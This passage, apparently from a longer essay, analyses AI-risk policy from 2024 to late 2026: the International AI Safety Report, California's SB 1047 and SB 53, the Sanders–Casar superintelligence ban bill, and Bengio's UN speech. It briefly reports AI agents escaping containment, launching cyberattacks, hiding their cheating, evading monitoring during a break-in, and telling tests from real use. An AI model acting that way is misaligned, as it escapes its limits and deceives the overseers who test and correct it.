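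The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement among experts by describing it. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. It set out three opinions about the following years: that a loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is modestly likely but deserves attention because it would be so severe. It did not average these opinions or put numbers on them. In his own writing, Bengio asks the people who see no danger to prove their case, but as chair of the report he gave all three opinions equal space, so a minister could cite it in support of any of them.

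The report also made the *evidence dilemma* a common term among officials. The experts noted that early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, and described ways to ease the dilemma, such as early-warning systems and rules that take effect only when certain evidence appears. They listed Bengio's own preference, that developers should provide evidence of safety before release, as one option among several.

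Unlike Bengio's own essays, the report gives the danger of acting too early as much weight as the danger of waiting. Sunak had already treated acting too early as the greater danger.

The United States soon showed less interest in either side. Less than two weeks after the first edition came out, governments met in Paris for another AI summit. US Vice President JD Vance told them that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. According to *Time*, Bengio confirmed a year later that the United States had declined to back the second edition. In that edition, the experts warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. If that continues, good evidence may become harder to collect while governments wait for it.

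### SB 1047

Bengio and Hinton's best chance of turning their warning into law came in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on "critical harms" from AI, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

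Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

In August 2024 Bengio and Hinton joined Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter supporting the bill. They called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that companies would need no licence or permission and would assess the risks themselves. They were asking for much less than Bengio had proposed to the Senate eight months earlier.

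OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. One of those Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as disinformation and discrimination. Elsewhere in the industry, Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by a wide margin.

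While Governor Gavin Newsom was considering the bill, he told an audience in San Francisco that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and could not solve everything. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the focus on large models could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI was developing.

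Newsom's first objection applies equally to the threshold Bengio had recommended to the Senate. A precautionary law has to say which systems it covers before anybody knows where the danger begins, so any threshold will look arbitrary to someone. Bengio would answer that a rough threshold is better than none and that regulators can adjust it. The objection may also have been convenient for Newsom, who began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

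He then consulted a group of experts, and in September 2025 signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report safety risks. It leaves out the earlier bill's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

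These laws give a rough idea of how long precaution takes. California's SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, took effect on 1 January 2026, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. Waiting for strong evidence works only if the evidence arrives more than that long before the disaster. It might not, given Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance of losing control within three years.

By September 2026, Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

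### The demand for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

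The signatories again gave no probability. Their first condition did not require one, because the ban would stay in place as long as scientists disagreed about the danger. Researchers' estimates in AI Impacts' latest survey differ so much that a broad consensus on safety is a long way off. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how many scientists could dissent from it. An opponent could fairly object that a determined minority of scientists might keep the ban in place forever.

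Lawmakers put a similar demand into bills nearly a year later. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the 2025 statement allowed for lifting the ban once scientists agree. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

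The bill's definitions are broad. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the ban covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains and any AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity". Roll Call reports that it also covers systems with warning signs of superintelligence, including the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Today's models lie to people in some tests, so a strict regulator could apply the deception criterion to systems now on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

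People with different estimates of the danger supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should play such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban because it wanted a more measured approach.

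### What MIRI's halt has won

No government has adopted MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt. MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to track AI chips and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. SB 1047's threshold was 100 times as high, and the bill would have regulated models above it rather than banned them.

The Sanders–Casar bill is the closest any officials have come in public. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that it would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. But Sanders and Casar argue from what AI could do, which doesn't require believing that everyone will almost certainly die. Sanders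 mentioned a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and said it would be irresponsible to let companies go further when their own leaders admit to losing control.

MIRI can point to how much more seriously people take the subject than in 2023, when reporters laughed at it. Eight days before the bill came out, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Washington. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Bannon and the head of the largest American trade union federation among the scheduled speakers. But Bengio and Hinton had also been asking for a ban since 2025, so nobody can tell from the bill whether they or MIRI influenced it more.

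Its prospects are poor. The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 of the roughly 185 House Republicans and 11 of the 44 other senators would have to join a united Democratic Party. Wiblin believes large majorities in both parties might accept whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches" for dangerous systems. Most of these resemble parts of SB 1047, and he does not list a ban.

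### September 2026 at the United Nations

On the day Sanders presented his bill, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* gave no probabilities. He conceded the future "remains uncertain and debated", but called the severity of the risks extraordinary and the dangers "real and imminent". He could be firmer than in 2023 because he could begin with events. AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, and he said independent experts had confirmed this. He told listeners who suspected a marketing stunt that he understood their distrust.

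As in his Senate statement, his central demand was that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He now added compulsory liability insurance, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and he wanted governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He left out the off-switch and the threshold for computing power. He also rejected the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could, saying "They can" in response to their argument that competition prevents it.

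Several governments were already moving in his direction. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada and 19 other countries had jointly called for stronger oversight the day before. But the United States has a veto in the Security Council, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that Trump had told the General Assembly that same Tuesday that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". He also promised to encourage superintelligence, though he was using the word to mean all AI. The Straits Times reports that on 14 September he had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

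Bengio's hedging did not protect him from that charge. A careful statement of uncertainty might persuade someone who thinks that people worried about AI exaggerate the danger, but Trump was saying that they had made it up, and his main concern was beating China. Bengio's best reply was the record of what AI agents had already done.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. SB 1047 would have made outside audits compulsory for the largest models two years earlier.

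### Money and declarations

The most concrete thing governments have given Bengio is funding. On 16 September, Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$214 million) to LawZero, a non-profit working on safe AI. This partly meets one of his 2023 requests, which was for several such laboratories, publicly funded by democracies. The award imposes no requirements on the companies whose systems worry him, which must have made it easier to grant.

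Governments spend far more on getting ahead in AI. That autumn, Canada announced an investment of 1.6 billion dollars in the AI company Cohere (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*), more than five times the whole LawZero award. The European Union is raising around €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

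Hinton encountered the same priorities in Dublin on 13 November, when he briefed the EU's 27 leaders at their first summit on AI. 24 Chasa reports that he had come to warn them that AI could escape human control within three years. Burne (2026) reports his warning that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI. The leaders also heard from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who told them that Europe needed speed and money.

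Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that the leaders called for faster adoption of AI while continuing to contain its risks. President Emmanuel Macron of France said there was "no time to lose", referring to investment. Estonia and Finland wanted a joint European system for responding to serious AI incidents. Nobody had expected major decisions from an informal meeting, and the leaders agreed only to return to the subject twelve weeks later, on 5 February 2027.

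They could wait a while because the EU already has the strictest relevant law. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code of practice that explains these duties and names loss of control as one of the risks. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said in Dublin that this experience would let Europe help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

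Four days before Dublin, Macron had gathered governments and AI companies for a joint declaration. The signatories, including Japan, Norway, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and a public collection of risk assessments. The declaration overlaps with the letter Bengio and Hinton signed in October, which asked for an international body to record every containment failure. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up. Nine days later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, whose government had signed the declaration, was still warning about the lack of global governance, as Euronews reported in *Carney warns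 lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

| Measure | Who first decides whether a model is safe | Penalty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's Senate proposal, 2023 | a regulator, on the developer's evidence | not specified | not law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | the developer, with yearly outside audits | up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first violation | vetoed |
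| EU AI Act, 2024 | the developer | up to 3% of worldwide turnover | law |
| SB 53, 2025 | the developer | up to $1 million per violation | law |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | a new federal department | up to 20 years in prison | proposed |
| White House accord, 2026 | the developer, with an outside auditor | none | signed |
| Paris declaration, 2026 | the developer, with independent assessments | none | signed |

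Bengio's proposal and the Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to convince a regulator before going ahead, but neither is law. The measures governments have adopted leave the first judgement to the developer. So the burden of proof, which is central to Bengio's precautionary case, has hardly shifted.

### Prestige, lobbying and incidents

Something other than the wording of the warnings may explain these results. Prestige clearly gave Bengio and Hinton access to policymakers, since an unknown researcher would not have chaired the international report or briefed 27 heads of government. But Bengio had won his Turing Award long before the summer of 2024, and SB 1047 failed despite both men's support. Running an AI company also seems to give about as much access as prestige does. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the United Nations on the same day as Bengio, and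 Mensch shared the programme in Dublin with Hinton.

Industry lobbying is a good explanation for what happened in California. Newsom's stated reasons resembled the companies' complaints, and SB 53 dropped most of what they had opposed. Lobbying explains less of what happened in Washington in 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for a slower pace or more oversight and Trump still refused. Other companies disagreed with them, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly mocked Hinton's estimate. Trump also had his own reason, since he believes that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins".

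The incidents seem to best explain the timing of government action. ExecutiveGov reports that in September ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents in urging their leaders to speed up pending bills. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio credited incidents and industry insiders more than his own years of warning. In The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026), he pointed to recent safety failures and warnings from people in the industry as signs that governments were near a turning point. He told CTV that "the events of the summer" had made the danger clear, according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*.

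Incidents alone were not quite enough, though. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, but the rush of proposals in Congress came seven weeks later, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser, Sam Silverman, who thought this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". Bengio had given the Senate his written statement almost three years earlier, so Silverman's remark, though only one adviser's impression, suggests that few members of Congress had noticed it.

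Coxon was blunter than Bengio, and MIRI could count that in its favour, though he was also an insider speaking soon after a major incident. Hawley's Senate subcommittee then heard a more hedged witness, the former OpenAI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said it was unclear when companies would completely automate AI research, but he guessed "about 50% chance by end of 2028".

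The earlier warnings may have mattered less visibly, by giving legislators proposals to use when they became alarmed. Bengio asked for an off-switch in 2023, and SB 1047 would have required one. Hindustan Times reports that by September 2026 the Democratic representative Ro Khanna backed kill switches and Trump had said he favoured them too. A kill switch would have helped little in July, when OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in for about eight days, because someone has to notice a problem before using the switch. This is a good argument for Bengio's less popular demand that developers prove their systems safe beforehand.
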